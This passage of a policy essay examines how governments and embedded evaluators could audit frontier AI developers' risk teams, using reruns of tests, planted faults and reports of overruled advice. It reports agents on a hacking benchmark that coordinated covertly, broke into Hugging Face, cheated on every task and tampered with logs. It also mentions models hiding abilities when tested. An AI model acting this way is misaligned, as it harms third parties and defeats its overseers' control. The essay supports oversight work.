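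A government that audits a firm's own controls must be able to punish failure, but nobody can do so under this accord. The accord could still help a company's risk staff, because the head of an internal safety team can now remind colleagues that the chief executive promised the president a working team. How much this helps will depend on whether anyone outside the company notices a broken promise.

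The same week, the president announced plans for federal officials to coordinate AI policy through a Super Intelligence Force. The force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

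Anthropic has circulated a competing draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Officials could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

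The draft would give a government agency a regular link to people who examine developers from the inside. But the threshold for reporting is high. If an evaluator found that a developer's testers were overworked and routinely ignored by managers, that would be a serious weakness but probably not an imminent risk. Bank examiners face a similar problem under their 2026 rule. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's.

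### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun doing this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

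Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the withheld information. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels investigate narrow topics and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on that level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

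Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, a choice that raises a conflict-of-interest problem familiar from other private auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company.

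OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups it chose have different tasks:

- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it will study how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.
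- Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI could detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward. OpenAI also intends to have it test the systems that monitor the models.
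- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's task is the closest to the audits at American meat plants. Goodfire's is the furthest from them, since its staff will do some of the searching themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's task looks much like contract work. If OpenAI came to rely on Goodfire's staff and hired fewer researchers of its own, this would be a small case of crowding out, though Goodfire may equally teach OpenAI's staff methods they would not have developed alone.

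Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls well short of the access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

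The rules on what employees say also limit what the public can learn. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at weekends. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, for example from the alert logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is better than saying nothing, but an engineer who needs the company's approval to be heard gets little of the outside support that Parker's theory relies on.

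### Who can check what

| Who checks | What is checked | Access rights | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Documents, and the model if documents are not enough; the Code of Practice adds who is responsible for risk | Can demand information and access to the model, including source code | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
| California, under SB 53 | Documents: the safety framework, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Receives reports, but not the test data behind them | Up to $1 million per violation |
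| New York, under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Documents of the same kind | Registration and reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Independent auditors in Illinois, under SB 315 | The developer's safety practices | No audits due until 2028 | None for missing an audit before 2028 |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model | Whatever the developer agrees to | None |
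| US CAISI | The model | Whatever the developer agrees to | None of its own |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | Whatever the company grants | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Models and the company's risk practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, with exceptions | Publication |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Models, tests and monitoring | Limited to each agreed task | Publication by the assessors, within agreed limits |

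The bodies that can impose penalties mostly see documents, while the people with the most access inside a company can only publish their findings. The European Commission comes closest to having both the power to penalize and close access, if it uses its information powers to ask about more than paperwork.

### What METR learned at OpenAI

METR had already worked inside OpenAI on limited terms, after OpenAI's models attacked another company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents (models that use software tools on their own) on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

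Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, write in the opening of their August report on their investigation that they spent six days at OpenAI and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. beSpacific reposted the opening in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

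The attack was much larger than earlier public accounts had suggested, which attributed it to one or two agents. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that investigators found about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

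Learning any of this required access to the agents' own records. An outsider could not have learned it from the released models or OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI's terms still determined much of what the investigators could study. OpenAI chose the period, 7 to 13 July, although the agents' activity had begun earlier. The visit was meant to last two days, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when the data proved insufficient. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. Comments on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, quote the report on these limits. One commenter also objected that the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

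The investigators were also short of time. Reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take about 146 working days, and three people on site for six days had at most 18 between them. They therefore had OpenAI's models read the records, using computing that would have cost a customer about $400,000. The main model they used had played a minor part in the incident, and the investigators noticed that the models' summaries sometimes made the agents' conduct sound more innocent than it was. A regulator with a permanent staff would have more time but would probably need the same kind of help.

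The report was about the agents, so it said much less about OpenAI's internal risk function. OpenAI's own 37-page account disclosed that the company had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

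OpenAI did not work out that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. When a law gives a developer 15 days or 72 hours to report an incident, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers it, so the law depends on the same staff and monitoring that failed here.

Some LessWrong commenters refused to call the investigation independent, since OpenAI could remove passages and decide whether to invite METR again. The investigators don't seem to have been protecting OpenAI, because their published findings made the incident seem worse. OpenAI's control over the dates and questions probably mattered more than its control over the text. The most useful questions for a regulator would have been why nobody at OpenAI noticed for a week, and whether anyone had warned that the agents could reach each other.

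Those questions may be answered in court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, describing the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and blaming an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. State lawyers can seek internal messages and question employees under oath, which OpenAI's assessors can't do. But the state can use these powers only after something has gone wrong, and OpenAI's lawyers will dispute what the evidence means.

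## How an AI institute could audit a developer's risk function

Courts examine a company's risk staff only after something has gone wrong. Before July 2026, a public auditor could have asked OpenAI who read its monitoring alerts and who had the authority to stop a test. No government regularly audits any frontier AI developer this way, and people who want more oversight disagree about whether one should.

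### What should a government check?

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply Coglianese's theory of management-based regulation to AI. They argue that regulators can't write fixed rules for most AI because it has too many uses and changes too quickly, and that regulators should instead require firms to look for the harms their systems could cause, act on what they find, and have people monitor the systems after release. One of their examples is a self-driving test car that hit and killed a woman crossing a road at night in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't identify her, and the human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. A regulator could hardly have written a rule for that combination in advance, but an outsider who reviewed the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

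In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models. They use SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, to show how a rule about models can miss its target. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month that OpenAI released the first version of o1 and the smaller o1-mini. These models did better at mathematics and coding because they spent longer reasoning about each question. o1-mini could outperform many larger models, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A law that covered any company spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, their illustrative figure, would apply regardless of how the company's models got their abilities.

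They also list dangers that no test of a model would reveal. A foreign government could steal a valuable training method, an employee could sabotage the safety systems, or the company could quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such acts. They consider requiring companies to publish information, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, hire independent safety auditors, and accept constant inspection like that at nuclear plants, but they don't choose between these options.

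The AI institutes grew out of a different approach, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes as governing the models themselves. It relies on testing models, safeguarding their inputs and outputs, and limiting access to their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The British institute's record is a good argument for leaving institutes to this work. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found that the British one began large-scale tests as soon as it had access. Companies might also be less open with testers who could get them fined.

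Others, such as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), want binding rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has gone back on or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped them.

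If an institute checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, the developer can pass by weakening the framework. Braithwaite's 1982 proposal addressed this by forbidding an agency to approve a company's rules unless they met minimum standards set by the legislature. An audit of AI developers would need a similar minimum, so advocates of binding rules and advocates of management-based rules need each other more than one would expect from their arguments.

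### Do the conditions for management-based rules hold?

Coglianese and Lazer recommend making firms manage a risk themselves if the harm is hard to measure and either the firms differ or their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI keeps changing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three major releases would come out while a regulator spent a year writing a rule.

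The harms are mostly hard to measure as well, since nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened. But a tester can count how often users manage to trick a model into explaining how to make a poison, and a regulator could set a limit on that. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted rules of this kind alongside management-based ones. They suggest, for example, that a regulator could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks for help with self-harm.

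The small number of firms is mostly an advantage. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, whereas California's safety inspectors had more than 700,000 workplaces to cover. An institute could get to know every developer and read every safety framework before it took effect, which the FDA lacked the resources to do with fish processors. But the institute would have few firms to compare, so it might not recognise that a risk team was unusually weak. One developer's refusal to cooperate would also leave a large part of the industry unexamined.

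Developers' motives are less encouraging. They already write safety frameworks, so they will plan without much pressure, but ARI's complaint suggests that they don't always follow their plans when that becomes expensive. Enforcing the plans has the drawback that Coglianese and Lazer describe, because California's penalty for breaking a framework gives a company's lawyers a reason to change "we will" to "we may".

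### The framework and the people who apply it

Suppose a developer runs 50 tests of dangerous abilities before it releases a model. Its safety framework promises to delay the release if the model would give "significant help" to someone making a biological weapon. The institute would begin by asking which test measures this, what score counts as significant, and who decides. As written, the promise is almost impossible to break, because the developer decides what is significant. An auditor can check a promise that, if the model answers more than 60% of the questions on a named test, the developer will delay the release until filters block 99% of attempts at misuse.

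Under Braithwaite's scheme, the agency would approve a company's rules or send them back for revision, after citizens' groups had a chance to comment. An institute without legal powers could only publish its comments, but the public and the developer's own risk staff would at least learn from them which promises mean little. Coglianese and Crum mention approval as an option for systems with a known history of problems. Limiting approval to those systems is sensible when a regulator has thousands of firms, but a regulator with ten developers could review them all.

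The framework must also specify when the developer has to repeat its tests. The European rules leave this to the developer, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither California's law nor New York's defines which changes require a new disclosure before the next report. A model that a company uses internally may change every week. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a reporting schedule that avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A developer would report at fixed intervals on any dangerous new abilities in any of its systems, and in between whenever it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

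The institute would then examine the risk team. Braithwaite wanted government inspectors to concentrate on whether a company's internal compliance group was independent, efficient and tough, and on how many offenders the company had disciplined. He had found that such a group could learn much more than an outsider. One American drug company sent three of its own inspectors to an Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The Australian government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. An American drug executive told Braithwaite that officers at his company answered only the questions that government inspectors asked, while its own compliance staff could ask anyone anything.

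The institute could ask an AI developer when its risk team received each of the last ten models and when the company released them. If the team got a model five days before release and the longest test takes eight days, the team couldn't have finished that test in time, however independent it looks on an organisation chart. The institute would also want to know how much computing time the team requested and how much it got, who sets its members' pay, and whether their bonuses depend on release dates.

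The institute would also need to check which versions of a model the team can test. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, internally, and that employees may be able to change a system's instructions or connect it to other systems. A team that tests only the version sold to customers would miss these risks. The institute should question staff as well as managers, since RAND found no benefit when California's inspectors merely cited employers for a missing safety document.

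### Rerunning a sample of the tests

The institute can also check whether the team's results are right. Suppose 5 of the 50 tests gave a wrong answer, and the institute chooses 10 of the 50 at random and runs them again. The first test it draws has 45 chances in 50 of being sound, the next has 44 in 49, and so on for ten draws. The chance that all ten are sound is therefore

(45 × 44 × … × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × … × 41) ≈ 0.31

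so the institute finds at least one wrong result about 69% of the time. The table shows how this changes with the number of mistakes.

| Wrong results among the 50 tests | Chance that 10 random reruns include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five mistakes, the institute would have to rerun 22 tests. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of how many mistakes there are. If one of ten reruns gives a different result, there could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 20 mistakes among the 50 tests. If all ten agree with the team's results, there could still be as many as 11. The institute should therefore respond to a single disagreement by rerunning more tests before it judges the team.

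Rerunning a random sample of tests also encourages the risk team to work more carefully than rerunning them all would. If the institute reran all 50, the team might leave the careful work to the institute, like the meat testers who relaxed because an inspector was checking too. If the team doesn't know which ten the institute will choose, it has to do all 50 properly.

The sample would miss several kinds of failure because a rerun repeats the developer's method. If a test's prompts don't push hard enough for dangerous information, or the model recognises the test and hides its ability, the institute will probably get the same wrong result. If a rerun exposes a faulty result only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the five falls from 69% to 42%. The institute could reduce this problem by designing its own versions of some tests.

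It would also miss tests that the team never ran. If the developer has no test of how well its model can manipulate people, checking the 50 results won't reveal that gap. The sample also covers only the models on the developer's list, and Kwon and Casper stress that regulators can't independently find out which systems a company runs internally.

Some tests matter much more than others. If correcting one wrong result would have triggered stricter safeguards, rerunning ten of the 50 tests at random has only a 20% chance of including it. The institute could instead rerun every test that decides something important. If there are six of these, four reruns remain for the other 44 tests. If five of those 44 contain mistakes, the chance of finding at least one falls to 39%. This is worth accepting because a mistake in a minor test does less harm.

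A correct result is no use if nobody acts on it. Rerunning past tests also would not have exposed the weak monitoring that let OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face unnoticed.

### Planted faults and overruled advice

A drug company's quality manager told Braithwaite how he caught his laboratory staff explaining away bad results. He suspected that when a product tested at 80% of its proper strength, they assumed the test was faulty and recorded 100%, so he began slipping understrength samples into their work to see whether they noticed. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this, and an AI institute would need either legal authority or the developer's permission to run a similar test.

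With permission, the institute could give the risk team a model secretly trained to fail a hacking test unless the instructions contained a particular word. It could put wrong answers into a test's answer key. Or it could have harmless agents exchange messages on a forbidden channel late on a Saturday, and time how long it took anyone to respond.

Planted faults would also let the institute estimate how many real ones the team misses. Suppose the institute plants 10 faults in a year and the team finds 6 of them, along with 12 real ones. If real faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, the team found about 60% of the real ones too, so there were about 20 and it missed about 8. The estimate is rough because planted faults may be easier to find and, with only ten of them, the team's true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But planting faults directly measures whether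 staff catch them, which hardly any study of meat plants, factories or banks has managed to do. The institute could repeat the exercise every year to see whether the team was improving or relying more on outsiders.

The institute should keep a sealed list of the faults it plants, tell one or two senior people about them, and remove them all afterwards. It should also count false alarms, because a team that raises an alarm about everything will catch every planted fault. Staff will probably over-report in this way if they expect to lose their jobs over a miss.

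None of this shows whether managers listen to their risk staff. Braithwaite proposed that a compliance director should have to tell the agency whenever managers overruled the compliance group, and should face criminal charges for failing to do so. He considered this stronger than a report to the board or to a committee of outside directors. Under this rule, if the head of an AI developer's risk team recommended two more weeks of testing and the chief executive released the model the next day, the institute would get a report with both sides' reasons. It wouldn't have to decide who was right every time. Managers would be more likely to have good reasons for overruling their risk staff if they knew the institute would read them.

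The institute would need to know how often risk staff object, as well as how often managers overrule them. Suppose one developer reports 20 objections, 4 of them overruled, and another reports none. The second may have excellent managers, but its staff may also have given up objecting, or learned to give their advice only in conversation. The institute should visit that developer first and talk to the staff privately.

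### Who acts on the findings

Ritchie and colleagues would keep the British institute as a source of expertise inside government, like the National Cyber Security Centre. It would inform a separate, independent regulator with supervisory and enforcement powers. They cite the argument that becoming the regulator would make it harder for the institute to work with companies on the science of safety. They add that the Trump administration might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach, which would be another reason not to make the institute a regulator.

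The two bodies could divide the work as follows.

| Finding | What the institute does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| A rerun gives a different result | Tells the developer and reruns more tests | Steps in only if the developer misses the deadline for correcting the result |
| The risk team lacks time, staff or access | Sets a deadline and publishes the finding if the developer misses it | Orders the change |
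| Managers overruled a serious warning | Sends the regulator the report and a technical opinion at once | Asks for the reasons and, if they are poor, delays or restricts the release |
| The developer hid or falsified information | Refers the case at once | Imposes a fine or stops use of the model |

The deadlines should run automatically, because supervisors who decide when to act can wait too long, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has another reason to delay.

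Automatic referral weakens the case for separating the institute from the regulator, because developers will know that what they tell the institute may reach the regulator. The institute could address this by having two teams. An audit team would use legal powers and refer what it finds, while a research team would work with developers voluntarily and pass on only signs of immediate danger. This would be difficult because both teams would need the same few specialists.

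The regulator also needs to publish its criteria. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration is regularly blocking frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria. A developer that doesn't know why officials stopped its model can't tell whether a better risk team would have helped. Its risk staff then can't use the sanction as an argument with their managers.

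In the United States, the enforcing body might be a private one under government supervision. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. The article proposes that all frontier developers would have to obey the organisation's rules, and could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. It treats the risk that industry would control the organisation as a problem of governance design. A Cato Institute article cites as a precedent the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American securities dealers, draws on the industry's expertise and keeps up with its pace.

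One attraction of this arrangement is that an industry body can inspect a larger share of a big industry than a government can. Braithwaite reports that the securities dealers' own association inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while government inspectors reached only 5.5% of the dealers outside it in 1969. But this advantage mostly disappears if there are only ten firms, because a government can inspect them all. Ten firms will also find it easier than thousands of dealers to agree on rules that suit them.

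### Using the developer's own auditors

A developer may already have internal auditors who do similar work to the institute's. They report to the board, and their job can include checking the risk team. Listed companies and banks normally have them. The European Code of Practice lets developers choose how to provide this kind of assurance. Gomez and colleagues, writing for a London research programme on AI governance, set out the options. They found little evidence that assurance at AI companies covers governance or checks whether a company follows its own framework. They had not tested their design with a developer, so their ratings of cost and usefulness are judgments.

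| What the auditors examine | Example | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do tests of dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do? | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Do monitoring alerts reach someone who acts on them? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Most slowly | Low |

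Governance is the easiest part to audit, but Gomez and colleagues warn against stopping there. They give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and policies on handling incidents. It hadn't fixed known vulnerabilities, and attackers used them in a major data breach in 2017.

An auditor's conclusions also depend on the evidence. Suppose a developer requires two people to agree before anyone closes a monitoring alert. The written policy proves only that the rule exists, and the software's settings prove only that the software asks for two names. An interview may reveal that one engineer uses a colleague's login at weekends, and the system's logs will show how often. An auditor who sees only the policy and the settings can say that the control is well designed, but not that it works. Professional standards therefore distinguish "reasonable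 assurance", which requires a minimum amount of evidence, from "limited assurance", which is all an auditor can offer with less.

An outside reviewer can be open about the limits of its evidence, as METR was in its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage by the company's models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions instead of inspecting the most sensitive evidence itself, and it identified where the evidence was strong and where it was limited.

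The institute could begin by repeating part of internal audit's work, for example by re-interviewing the staff from 3 of the last 12 audits. If it reaches the same conclusions, it can rely on internal audit to check governance and have its own specialists test models. If it doesn't, it should tell the board and do more of the checking itself. Either way, the head of internal audit can warn managers that the institute will look at the same files, which should give internal audit more influence.

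The institute has to keep repeating some audits, though. If it stopped, managers would have a reason to press their auditors to approve a fix early. The Federal Reserve's new reliance on banks' internal audit carries the same danger.

The institute also has to decide how often to ask for audits. High-risk areas are normally audited once a year, but a developer may put out about three major releases in that time. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits suit governance, and recommend quick reviews of six to eight weeks after unexpected events such as safety incidents. Automated checks can monitor logs continuously, though someone then has to audit the checks. Even good audits can crowd out safety work, because the people who answer the auditors' questions are often the safety staff. If each audit takes two weeks of the risk team's time, quarterly audits would use eight weeks a year, or about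 15% of its time.

A developer also has to choose who does the auditing. Its own employees know its systems and don't need to take secrets outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Employees also shouldn't audit controls they recently helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it may also want to sell the developer other services, as critics feared with Accenture's work for Anthropic. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. A company can also start with outsiders and build its own team later. The British online bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

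### Objections

The British institute and its American counterpart can't do any of this without the developers' consent. Voluntary audits would probably attract the developers that need them least, much as the clear gains under the American Audit Policy came at sites with clean records. A voluntary institute could still publish a list of what each developer refused, such as tests with planted faults or interviews with staff, which would put some pressure on reluctant ones. But it couldn't force them to change anything, so governments that want an institute to fill the whole role will have to legislate.

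A small country has less room to make demands on developers. Ritchie and colleagues warn that developers might leave the British market if Britain demanded more of them than they already do elsewhere. They recommend principles-based requirements that build on companies' existing commitments and the EU's rules. A duty to admit auditors should be easier for developers to accept than a rule that changes their product, though it may worry companies that want to keep their methods secret.

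Even with legal powers, an institute would depend on developers for information and skills. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to keep relying on developers to understand the risks, even if independent auditing expands far beyond its current capacity. According to the Cato Institute article, existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate these risks. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee companies, but only oversight could make companies hand it over.

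This audit is partly a response to this dependence. The institute needs less skill to judge whether a team caught a planted fault than to find every fault itself, because it already knows what the planted fault is, although designing a realistic one is hard. Permanent access would help with the circular problem. Kwon and Casper compare AI regulation with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. METR has six people at Anthropic. Placing six at each of eight developers would take 48 people, which is few for a national agency, though it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

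Giving auditors access creates a security risk, since an auditor's laptop could be the easiest way to steal a model. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and monitored sessions with time limits. OpenAI used similar limits when it gave Apollo temporary access to the private reasoning of two of its models.

Koonin (2026), of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their own countries, but that a verification problem makes enforcing rules on frontier development fundamentally different from controlling earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. An institute can't do much about this abroad, because it can't enter a foreign laboratory that refuses to admit it. At home, it only has to verify that the developer's own staff look for dangers, find most of them and can get a release delayed, rather than verify everything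 the developer builds.

Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. An AI institute would be particularly at risk because it would see the same ten companies every year, and its staff might hope to work for them. Governments could move auditors between developers, make them wait before joining one, and have a second institute repeat some of the audits. Reporting numerical results also helps, because an auditor who has become too friendly can describe a risk team as "broadly effective" but will find it harder to explain why the team missed seven of ten planted faults. A friendly auditor could still plant easy faults, so someone outside the institute should choose some of them.

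Developers would also want to use a favorable audit as proof that their models are safe. A company could tell customers that a government had checked its safety work even if the institute had rerun only 10 of the company's 50 tests and never seen the models the company uses internally. The institute should publish what it examined, what it couldn't see and how much assurance its findings provide, and developers should have to quote the limits along with the result.

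An audit's legal effect matters more than its publicity. American courts have accepted some compliance programmes as a defence without asking whether they work, as Krawiec complains. If a favourable audit reduced liability in the same way, the developer's lawyers would want an audit that was easy to pass, and its risk staff would work to satisfy the auditors. Legislators could avoid this by stating that an audit is no defence. Courts could still consider how the developer responded to the faults the audit found.
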